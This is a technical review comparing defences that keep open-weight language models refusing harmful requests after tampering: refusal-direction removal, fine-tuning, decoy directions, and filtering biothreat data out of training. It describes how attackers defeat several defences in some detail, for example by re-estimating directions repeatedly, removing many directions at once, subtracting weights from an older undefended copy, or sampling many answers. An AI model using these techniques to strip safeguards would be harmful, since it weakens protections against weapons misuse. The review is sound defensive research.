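TAR lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 21 points, and the edit then made its ordinary replies worse. A model that writes poor answers to ordinary requests probably also writes poor answers to harmful ones, and a judge may not count those as harmful. TAR also did more damage to the smallest Llama, which refused 5.4% of harmless requests and scored 22.9 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.5% and 29.0 without the defence.

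SEAM lowered MMLU scores less, by about 5 points. Wang and colleagues measured an even smaller loss on Llama 2 7B, from 45.8% to 45.0%, and their SEAM model refused fewer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (16% instead of 24%). But an attacker can edit a SEAM model without setting off the collapse that protects it from fine-tuning. In one edited copy, the general knowledge score fell by 1.5 points and replies to ordinary requests moved closer to the reference answers. These scores come from that copy alone, so other copies behind the 93% on HarmBench may not have kept their abilities.

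### A workshop study without weight edits

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, supports the general point but adds less evidence about weight edits than its title suggests. It tested three models under what it calls training-free tampering: Qwen3.5-9B, which has had ordinary safety training; SafeLM-1.7B, which learned safe behaviour during pretraining; and Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructive safeguard, the same type of defence as SEAM.

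One group of attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, so it provides no evidence about edits. The other group removed the refusal direction from the model's activations as it ran, which is equivalent to a weight edit only if the attacker removes the direction after every write to the residual stream. The attacker did not save a changed checkpoint in either case.

Both kinds of attack substantially increased harmful replies, and the study concludes that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning remain brittle. The result for the self-destructive Llama agrees with Kuo and colleagues. The results for SafeLM and Qwen support the conclusion less strongly, because SafeLM's safety pretraining was not mainly meant to resist fine-tuning and Qwen had no such defence.

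### What TamperBench adds

*TamperBench* is a much larger comparison, covering 21 models, but it does not test direction removal, although it describes the method as an accessible way to strip safeguards. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the ninth disturbs the model's internal activity without changing its weights. One of the defended models, ReFAT, was trained against simulated direction removal, but the benchmark tested it only with these other attacks.

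The benchmark shows how well defences resist the kind of attack they were built for. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. They kept the trial that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. A judge scored answers from 0 to 1 for whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Each of the 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

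The published TAR version of Llama 3 8B had a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. This supports the suspicion that TAR gets some of its resistance by damaging the model.

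The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to two versions of Llama 3 8B and to Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the instruction-trained Llama, but it had no effect on the other two models. With Booster and three other methods, scores stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both the instruction-trained Llama and Qwen3-8B.

Some of these methods work against the weaker attacks their developers designed them to resist. When the attacker was limited to 64 training steps on data with 2% harmful examples, a carefully tuned Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. But under full-strength fine-tuning, every tested version of Booster and TAR scored at least 0.82. A developer therefore can't assume that these defences stop fine-tuning and that weight edits are the only remaining threat.

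### Did the defences ever promise to stop edits?

One could argue that TAR and SEAM were built to resist fine-tuning, so a successful edit made without training doesn't contradict their papers' claims. How far this is true depends on the defence and the attack.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the TAR paper, explicitly excludes attacks that act through the model's input, such as prefilling. But its definition of tampering covers any attack that directly modifies the weights, which includes direction removal, and that edit takes less compute than the 500 fine-tuning steps the paper allows an attacker. The paper also calls a safeguard tamper-resistant only if it holds against "a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks". It tests only fine-tuning attacks, so its results can't establish that a safeguard meets this standard.

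SEAM's formal claim is narrower, because Wang and colleagues define the attacker as someone who fine-tunes the model on harmful questions and answers. This definition excludes direction edits. They also describe the method more broadly, as a step towards models with resilience against "malicious manipulation attempts" and as an "inescapable dilemma for adversaries". The dilemma is between training too weakly and ruining the model, so an attacker who never trains the model doesn't face it. For future work, Wang and colleagues list attacks that pursue harmful tasks while preserving the model's abilities, which direction removal can do with little compute.

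The reply therefore fairly defends the SEAM paper's formal claims, but is only partly fair for TAR. It doesn't help a developer much in deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because attackers aren't bound by a paper's threat model. The strongest case for TAR is still as a way to suppress dangerous knowledge, but Kuo and colleagues tested only the version that protects refusals.

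## Do defences built against direction removal work?

Defences target each stage of direction removal. Some train the model to refuse without the direction, or to refuse in more than one way. Others shrink or distort the difference in activity that the attacker measures. One defence lets the edit succeed but makes many of the model's answers wrong.

### Training refusal to survive removal

ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), which Lei Yu and colleagues published in 2024, applies the attack during training. In the version that Brugere and colleagues rebuilt from the paper, the trainer measures the refusal direction every four steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. With a probability of one half, it erases this direction from the last three-quarters of the layers as the model runs, and it trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. The model therefore also has to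 base its refusals on something other than this direction.

DeepRefusal removes refusal directions at random during training, so that the model has to rebuild its refusals. Kuo and colleagues proposed ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) as an addition to defences against fine-tuning. ART removes the direction from the layer where its removal does the most damage.

All three methods train against a direction calculated from average activity. Brugere and colleagues object that harmful and harmless prompts still produce different activity in the trained model. An attacker can measure the difference at another layer or token, or with other prompts, and may find a direction that the training did not cover. According to *Fool's Gold*, the escape rate in ART's own tests was still 49% to 68% against variants of direction removal.

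### Why ReFAT looks strong in one study and weak in another

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested ReFAT and their own defence on Llama 3 8B. Direction removal succeeded on 85.1% of harmful requests without a defence and on 4.4% with ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues tested ReFAT on eight other models under five attacks. The models with ReFAT had an average harm score of 0.586, worse than the 0.499 of the undefended models.

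The success rate against ReFAT depends on the attack. The 4.4% comes from removing one direction per layer, measured in the standard way. When Muhamed and colleagues used an automated tool that tries 200 versions of the weight edit, the rate was 85.3%, close to the 88.7% against the undefended model.

The success rate also doesn't measure how useful the model still is. The ReFAT version of Llama 3 fully answered only 60.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model. After plain direction removal, its score on a conversation test fell from 7.37 to 2.46 out of 10, so some of its apparent resistance came from useless replies.

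The two groups also tested different versions of ReFAT. On Llama 3, Muhamed and colleagues used a checkpoint that others had trained and released. When they trained ReFAT themselves on five more models, plain removal succeeded on less than 9% of requests for three of them but on 53% for GLM-4 9B and 58% for Mistral 7B. Brugere and colleagues wrote their own code because no public code existed. Their version may have damaged the models' existing safety training. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the harm score under prefilling, which doesn't involve a refusal direction, rose from 0.101 to 0.528. They later tried 100 versions of ReFAT with different settings on that model, and the best of the three they report still scored below the undefended model overall.

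Both studies tested Mistral 7B, and their results for it roughly agree. Muhamed and colleagues found that ReFAT lowered the success rate of plain direction removal from 86% to 58%, and Brugere and colleagues found that it lowered the harm score from 0.72 to 0.59. Together, the studies suggest that ReFAT can protect some models well against the edit it simulates, but that it doesn't reliably protect other models or stop an attacker who searches for other edits.

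### Spreading refusal out

Other defences try to give the attacker more to remove. Extended refusal, which Harethah Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model on refusals that spread over many tokens, so that the refusal depends less on the first few words. Fail-closed alignment follows the engineering principle that a system should stay safe when one part fails. The model would have several independent mechanisms for refusing, so disabling one would leave the others in place.

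However, direction removal erases the same direction at every token, so a longer refusal helps only if the model uses different directions at different points. The published evidence is also thin. According to the survey by Brugere and colleagues, the original tests of extended refusal covered one attack on three models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and did not compare it with any other defence.

Spreading refusal across layers doesn't seem to help either. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the direction from one layer at a time, refusals fell noticeably for 42 of the 48 layers in Yi 1.5 9B, but for only 8 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B. Removing it from every layer, which an attacker can do without knowing which layers matter, still succeeded on 85% of requests in both models.

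Independent mechanisms would therefore have to use directions that the attacker's measurement misses, or so many directions that removing them all ruins the model. Labunets found that varied refusal openings spread refusal over more directions, which suggests that training can move a model this way. Achieving the same effect by editing the weights afterwards looks harder. Muhamed and colleagues tried to scatter refusal over eight random directions, but gave up after poor early results.

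### Making harmful and harmless activity overlap

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, reduces the difference that the attacker measures. Let *p* be how far the residual stream extends along the refusal direction at the last token of a prompt. The separability ratio for a layer is

$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

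The ratio is the squared gap between the two averages divided by the sum of the two groups' variances. If harmful prompts average 5 and harmless ones average 1, and both have a variance of 1, the ratio is 16 / 2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 2 and 1.5 and raises both variances to 4, the ratio falls to 0.25 / 8, or about 0.03, and the two groups almost completely overlap. Multiplying all the activity by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so training can't lower it just by making the activity weaker.

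Training could easily lower the ratio by making the model forget the difference between harmful and harmless requests. INSEP therefore also trains the model to repeat its original refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts, and to refuse even when someone has prefilled the start of a compliant reply. At each step, the trainer draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, measures the direction again and lowers the ratio in the layer where it is highest. The default version takes 150 steps.

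On Llama 3.2 1B, this removed almost all of the signal along the measured direction. Before training, a harmful prompt scored higher along that direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% afterwards, which is about chance. But another direction, which accounted for how activity varies within each group, still separated the prompts 99.9% of the time.

An attacker could remove that direction instead. When Brugere and colleagues tried this, the harm score was only 0.036, compared with 0.395 for the same attack on the undefended model. They note that this direction already separates the prompts at the first layer, before the model could have processed a refusal, and conclude that it reflects what the prompts are about. INSEP's refusals must depend on something that neither edit removes, but the researchers don't identify what that is.

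They then compared seven defences under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth is prefilling. The table's composite score combines low harm with the quality and usefulness of the replies, so higher is better. The last column counts the models on which a defence had a lower average-attack composite than no defence.

| Defence | Mean harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack | Below undefended |
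|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 of 8 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 of 8 |
| Undefended | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |

INSEP's lead is large, and it grows when the attacker can pick the best attack. But its harm scores on Mistral 7B still ranged from 0.23 to 0.37 across the five attacks, and on Phi-4 the defended model refused 22% of harmless test prompts.

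The comparison also favours INSEP somewhat. Brugere and colleagues chose its training data by testing different versions on Llama 3.2 1B, but mostly ran the other defences with their published settings. ART's published learning rate was meant for training all the weights and is too low for the small set of added weights they trained, but they corrected it on only two of the eight models. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, they tried 100 versions of each of five defences. The best versions of representation rerouting, AMRA and ART had composites between 0.73 and 0.76, compared with 0.86 for INSEP's default version and 0.95 for its best. The best version of representation rerouting still had a harm score of 0.82 under plain direction removal, which is not apparent from its average.

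More than half of INSEP's gain on Qwen2.5-7B came from the additional training on refusals and ordinary answers, rather than from making activity overlap. The undefended model had a composite score of 0.471. Training without the separability ratio, and without selecting the most separable prompts, raised it to 0.692, and the full method raised it to 0.878. The ratio mattered most against weight edits, where it helped lower the harm score under plain removal from 0.430 to 0.052.

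### Giving the attacker a false direction

DDO (decoy direction optimisation), the defence that Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, instead leaves the real difference in place and adds a much larger false one.

An MLP contains thousands of units, each of which reads the residual stream and writes a fixed vector back to it, scaled by how strongly the unit responds. DDO takes one unit that contributes little in each of several layers, and rewrites it to read how far the stream extends along the refusal direction *r*. If that distance is *a*, the unit writes

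$$\frac{s\,\beta a^2}{1 + e^{-\beta a}}\; u$$

where *u* is a decoy direction at right angles to *r*, and *s* and β set its strength. For large positive values of *a*, the output grows with the square of *a*, so harmful prompts produce a much larger decoy than harmless ones.

Take *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), *u* = (0, 0, 1) and *s* = β = 1. A harmless prompt with *a* = 1 produces a decoy of 0.7, and a harmful one with *a* = 3 produces a decoy of 8.6. The real difference between them is 2*r* = (1.2, 1.6, 0), but the attacker measures (1.2, 1.6, 7.8), which points mostly along the decoy direction *u*. Removing the measured direction from a vector along *r* reduces its component along *r* by only about 6%.

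Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how far the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction):

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{D - \rho}$$

*D* is the strength of the decoy in the measured difference, ρ is the strength of everything else in it, and ρ_R is the part of ρ that belongs to refusal. In the example, the formula gives 2 / (7.8 − 2) = 0.34, and the actual overlap is 0.25.

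If the attacker removes *k* directions, *D* becomes the strength of the *k*th strongest decoy. A defender with a fixed total strength *B* can give each of *k* equal decoys at most *B*/√*k*. Splitting a total strength of 7.8 equally over four decoys gives each one 3.9, and the limit becomes 2 / (3.9 − 2) = 1.05. The overlap can never exceed 1, so this limit guarantees nothing. A defender must therefore choose between one strong decoy and several weaker ones.

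The proof covers a single fixed measurement. It also concerns directions rather than replies, so concluding that a small overlap leads to few harmful replies requires a further assumption.

Decoys pointing in random directions hardly helped, as attacks still succeeded 72.3% of the time, so DDO adjusts the decoys by gradient descent against a simulated attack. The other weights stay frozen, and one run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor. How a decoy responds to *a* also matters. Muhamed and colleagues tried decoys that grow in proportion to *a*, and attacks still succeeded 92% of the time. They also tried a rotation that moves refusal to a new direction, and attacks succeeded 68% of the time. Both defences failed this often because someone who measures the defended model finds the new direction.

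The table compares DDO with defences that need more training, all applied to Llama 3 8B. Representation rerouting trains a model to redirect its activity on harmful text, and RepBend is a related method. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Plain removal succeeds | Automated weight search succeeds | Repeated re-estimation succeeds (worst round) | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
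| Undefended | 85.1 | 88.7 | 73 | 94.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

Against the first two attacks, DDO works about as well as methods that need 30 to 450 times as much computing per run, but RepBend resists the automated search much better. Plain removal also succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests to 12 other models, with settings tuned for each model.

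Repeated re-estimation is more damaging. The attacker removes one direction, measures the model again with that removal active, removes the new direction as well, and continues for up to eight rounds. Against a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys, built to resist this attack, the success rate was 0% after one round, 28% after three and 65% after five. Each round takes about two minutes. The undefended model reached 73% under the same judge, so DDO lowered the success rate by only 8 percentage points. The attack also reduced the DDO model's quality more. Its conversation score fell from 7.67 to 6.17 by the fifth round, while the undefended model still had 7.47 at its peak. The best defence in this comparison, RepBend, still allowed a 58% success rate.

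An attacker can also remove many directions at once. With the single-decoy version, removing one direction worked on 4% of requests, removing 16 worked on 39%, and removing 32 worked on 79%, compared with 80% for the undefended model. Muhamed and colleagues report no quality scores for this test, so it's unclear how useful the edited models would be.

The paper also tests an attack that tries to find and delete the decoy units before running plain removal. The success rate never exceeded 17%. Deleting all the decoys should leave a model nearly as easy to attack as the undefended one, so the attempts may have missed the right units, or the attacker may have kept using directions measured before the deletion. The paper doesn't establish which, so the result is only weak evidence that an informed attacker couldn't undo the defence.

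AMRA, which Nathan Truong proposed in 2026, hides refusal without adding a decoy. It changes the matrices that write the refusal signal so that the signal appears under random "aliases", then adjusts the matrices that read it to match. This requires a calculation on the weights but no training. In tests by Brugere and colleagues, AMRA often kept harm low by damaging the model. On Gemma 2 2B, its harm scores were below 0.01, but only 17% of its replies directly addressed the question. A tuned version for Qwen2.5-7B did much better. No attack raised its harm score above 0.025, though it refused 16.5% of harmless prompts and lost about 8 points on a test of general knowledge. AMRA may therefore be better than its average results suggest, but the evidence for this comes from one trained copy.

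### Letting the attack succeed and spoiling the answers

*Fool's Gold*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, assumes that attackers can remove a model's refusals. The defended model refuses harmful requests as usual, but once someone removes its refusals, it tends to answer with fluent instructions that contain a critical mistake. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong has to check them all, which is slow and expensive for chemical and biological work.

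The developer first removes the refusals from a private copy of the model and collects its harmful answers. The model then rewrites each answer with one critical element changed so that the procedure fails. During training, the developer simulates direction removal and rewards the model for producing these flawed answers in that state. With the simulation off, the developer trains the same weights to keep refusing harmful requests and to answer harmless ones as before. In a second stage, the developer samples new answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to those that would work.

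Russinovich taught Qwen3 14B to write a harmless marker phrase on certain prompts, to test whether training can make a behaviour appear only once a model has been attacked. After training under simulated removal, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, the rates were 78% before and 0.14% after.

Eight models went through the full test. The table gives the percentage of answers to new harmful requests that contained a fatal flaw, meaning a mistake that makes the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. Both columns show models whose refusals had been removed.

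| Model | With Fool's Gold | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 89.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.7 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 65.4 | 6.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.2 | 13.6 |

The smallest Qwen model missed the target of 40% flawed answers. The version tested had been through only the first training stage, and it gave flawed answers barely more often than the undefended model. gpt-oss-20b met the target, but nearly half of its answers were already flawed without the defence.

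An attacker can sometimes get around flawed answers by repeating the request. In one attack, a program sampled 64 answers to each request and combined the most common value for each critical element. This produced a complete and correct procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3 14B, 6 of 24 on Gemma 4 and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5 27B. On Qwen3.5 27B, the defence makes single answers unreliable but usually doesn't protect the information against repeated sampling. The defence worked better on Qwen3 14B partly because that model often repeated the same mistake, so the most common value could be false.

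False answers can also be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might be more dangerous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs of undefended models. Someone who innocently downloads an edited copy would also receive confident errors without knowing that the developer had planted them. Russinovich therefore treats disclosure as a condition of deployment and does not claim that the false answers are reliably safe.

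### No fine-tuning and a simple measurement

The defences that preserve refusal are mostly designed for attackers who don't train the model. Muhamed and colleagues explicitly rule out fine-tuning, and it is classed as a separate problem in INSEP's threat model. In the 100-step fine-tuning test by Brugere and colleagues, the model defended with INSEP had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727. An attacker blocked by INSEP can therefore switch to fine-tuning with little effort. Kuo and colleagues meant ART to be combined with a defence against fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues tested it alone, but existing fine-tuning defences fail at full strength anyway.

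*Fool's Gold* holds up better against some kinds of training, because removing refusals gives the model no information about which of its answers are true. In tests on Qwen3 14B, reinforcement learning that rewarded compliant answers left more than half of them fatally flawed. Fine-tuning on harmless text cut the flawed share from 83% to 42%, but mainly by making answers vaguer. The share of critical elements that were correct stayed at 16%.

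Fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers from another model whose refusals had been removed was more effective. It reduced fatal flaws to 30% and raised the share of correct elements to 38%, compared with 53% for the undefended model without any repair. An attacker with a second source of information can undo much of the defence, but may need the defended model less.

Most of the defences also rely on the attacker measuring refusal in a fairly simple way. INSEP targets the difference between two averages, and DDO distorts the same difference. Of the five attacks tested against INSEP, the strongest on four of the eight models removed several directions found with a self-organising map, but its average harm score was still only 0.113. A curved boundary, which can pick out patterns that no single direction captures, still separated harmful from harmless activity in the INSEP model almost perfectly.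 Finding this boundary doesn't tell the attacker how to edit the weights, because a boundary that classifies prompts doesn't necessarily control refusal. Brugere and colleagues know of no weight edit that uses such a boundary, but expect someone to develop one.

Nobody has published a test of repeated re-estimation against INSEP, although that attack undid most of DDO's protection. Neither study tried arbitrary-rank ablation, which worked better than direction removal on some of the newer models Young tested. No one has compared the two defences under the same attacks, because Brugere and colleagues ran their tests before DDO came out.

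### Why an undefended copy in public defeats a later defence

All of these methods work only if the attacker has no undefended copy of the same model. *Fool's Gold* states that the defence fails if such a copy is public, and Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has never had access to the original checkpoint.

Suppose a developer publishes a model in March and a hardened version with the same knowledge and abilities in June. Someone who wants a version that doesn't refuse can download the March copy and remove its refusal direction in the usual way, however well the June version resists attack. Taking the March copy down doesn't help once other people have it.

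An attacker who wanted to edit the new version could still use the old, undefended copy, because subtracting the difference between their weights removes the defence. With DDO, the difference would also show which units are decoys. The attacker might also be able to use the original refusal direction, since DDO hides the model's own refusal mechanism from measurement but leaves it in place. With *Fool's Gold*, an attacker could avoid the false answers by asking the old copy instead.

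A defence of this kind therefore has to be in the weights at the first release. The developer also has to keep earlier checkpoints private, including previews and any version that partners might leak. Publishing the base model is less risky, because an attacker would still have to train it to follow instructions.

This limits the value of DDO's speed, one of its main advantages. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that, because the method takes only minutes, hosting platforms could harden models that other people upload. But the original version of a popular model is usually public already, so an attacker could use that instead of the hardened copy. The speed is more useful to a developer who is about to release a new model. It could also help with an upgrade that is much more capable than anything already public. Attackers could still use an older model that is easier to edit, so the defence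 would protect only the difference in ability between the two.

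## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model help?

The defences described so far aim to keep a model refusing, or to spoil its answers once it stops. A developer can also leave dangerous facts out of the training data, so that the model never learns them. If someone then removed its refusals, the model would answer dangerous questions, but its answers would contain little dangerous information.

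### Willingness and ability

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured willingness and ability separately in models that write code. They wanted flawed programs for training software that detects flaws, so they asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite 70 safe Python programs to include SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an outsider's input run as a database command. They did this three times per program, both before and after removing several refusal directions from the weights. Three automatic tools checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything any tool flagged. All figures are percentages.

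| Model | Programs | Refused before edit | Flaw added before edit | Flaw added after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Web applications | 0 | 32 | 25 |
| 3 billion weights | Short snippets | 7 | 50 | 48 |
| 7 billion weights | Web applications | 73 | 22 | 90 |
| 7 billion weights | Short snippets | 5 | 94 | 89 |
| 14 billion weights | Web applications | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| 14 billion weights | Short snippets | 100 | 0 | 97 |

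The edit brought refusals to 2% or less in every row. The largest model already had an ability that it showed only after the edit. The smallest model had hardly refused before, so the edit did not improve its results. When that model failed, it often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. The study covers one model family and one very well-known flaw, on which the two larger models did about equally well. On a harder task, they too might have failed for lack of ability.

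Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine willingness and ability in one number:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge. The safety gap is the increase in the product of compliance and accuracy when someone removes the safeguards. If a model complies with 4% of dangerous requests and scores 70% on the test, the product is about 0.03. If an edit then raises compliance to 90% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the product is 0.63 and the gap is 0.60.

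They measured the gap in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, using both direction removal and fine-tuning on all but the largest, which they only fine-tuned. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. The alterations barely changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% to 85%, so the gap was wider for larger models. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while direction removal hardly affected it.

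Multiplying compliance by accuracy overstates the danger from models that know little. Guessing gives 25% on WMDP, so a model that knew nothing and answered everything would still score 0.25. But the product does separate two kinds of safeguard. Refusal training lowers compliance, which an edit can raise again, while leaving knowledge out lowers accuracy, and there is no obvious way for removing a refusal direction to raise accuracy.

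### How Deep Ignorance filtered the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this approach on a language model of substantial size. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

Another language model extracted technical terms from papers on the subject to build a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept documents with fewer than two, about 92% of the main training text. The strong filter discarded all the others. The weak filter did the same in the main stage of training, but in a shorter final stage it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept some of them. The most thorough version of this filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

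The blocklist was deliberately broad. On a test set that included ordinary web text, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were irrelevant. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. They acknowledge that standard tests could miss some effects, and that their models were weaker than other open models of similar size.

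Measuring the models' remaining knowledge was harder, because a model can answer some WMDP questions correctly without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore separated out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | All questions | Answerable from the options alone | Remaining questions |
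|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

On the remaining questions, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. When the test scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their remaining margin may therefore come more from skill at multiple-choice tests than from knowledge of biology.

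### How much fine-tuning it withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. They fine-tuned them on the papers on biological threats for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected after training, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the protection provided by representation rerouting, which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking.

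The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, about 0.2% of the processor time used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much, and that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, because the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

A later test with different training data needed far fewer steps. In their comparison of defences, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, but at 0.00003 it passed 60% after about 126. The learning rate alone can't explain the drop from 10,000 steps to 126, because O'Brien and colleagues used 0.00002, which is between these two rates. Training on WMDP questions probably matters more,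 because it also teaches the model how to pass the test. An attacker who wants usable instructions gains less from that than the score suggests.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) make a more direct challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Before fine-tuning, they changed the model's weights without changing its output. Attention compares tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying every query by 8 and dividing every key by 8 doesn't change the result. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a dot product of 5, and so do (8, 16) and (0.375, 0.125). But the rescaled weights respond differently to a training step of the same size. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on WMDP biology questions after 293 training steps.

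| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for rescaling, but this goes further than their results. The rescaled filtered model caught up on the questions it had trained on but was still six points behind on new ones, and that difference is uncertain with three runs per model. The comparison also uses an unfiltered model that was not rescaled. The last row shows that rescaling can slow an unfiltered model down too, although an attacker could reverse that.

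They also give a simple example of why missing knowledge can be easy to learn. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *a*, which starts at 0, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the task. If every input is 1 or −1 and the correct output equals the input, one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and every output is then correct. How fast a real model relearns a subject likewise depends on both what the developer left out and what else the model has learned.

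### What follows for edits made without training

*Deep Ignorance* tested three kinds of tampering: fine-tuning on papers about biological threats, fine-tuning on harmless text, and optimised disturbances of the model's internal activity. None of these is a training-free edit. Direction removal would have had little to remove, because the models had no formal instruction training and so had not learned to refuse in the usual way.

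The case for filtering against such edits therefore rests on argument. Removing a refusal direction adds no facts about a pathogen, so it can release only what the model has already learned. Rescaling queries and keys adds no facts either, since it leaves every answer unchanged. Filtering is in a stronger position than a refusal-based defence because it doesn't depend on where the attacker measures or how many directions they remove.

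Adding a weight difference is an exception, because the difference can carry knowledge from another model. If someone fine-tuned the filtered model on the missing papers and published the change in weights, others could add that change to their own copies. No one would need to do that training if an unfiltered version of the same model were available, such as the one O'Brien and colleagues released for research.

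### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological threats, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

Adding representation rerouting to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked. Rerouting is also a change made after training, so it might be vulnerable to the same edits as other such defences.

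The weakness matters most for models that work as agents and can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the model may add little. This is true when the answer is in one abstract, but it is less reassuring when the task requires combining many sources that the person couldn't follow alone. Filtering helps most when the missing facts are hard to find.

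### Unlearning after training

Filtering means training a new model from scratch, which is expensive. Unlearning is cheaper because the developer starts with a finished model and trains it to lose a particular kind of knowledge. RMU, a widely used method, pushes the model's activity on the unwanted text towards a random vector and keeps its activity on other text the same. An unlearned model may still hold the knowledge but no longer use it. Che and colleagues found signs of this when they tampered with one unlearned model and restored most of its lost accuracy.

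Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared RMU with filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to reach that point as the model treated with RMU, and a model trained with only the medical words and phrases blanked out needed 13 times as many. RMU had made the model much worse at predicting medical text, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, which suggests that the knowledge was still there.

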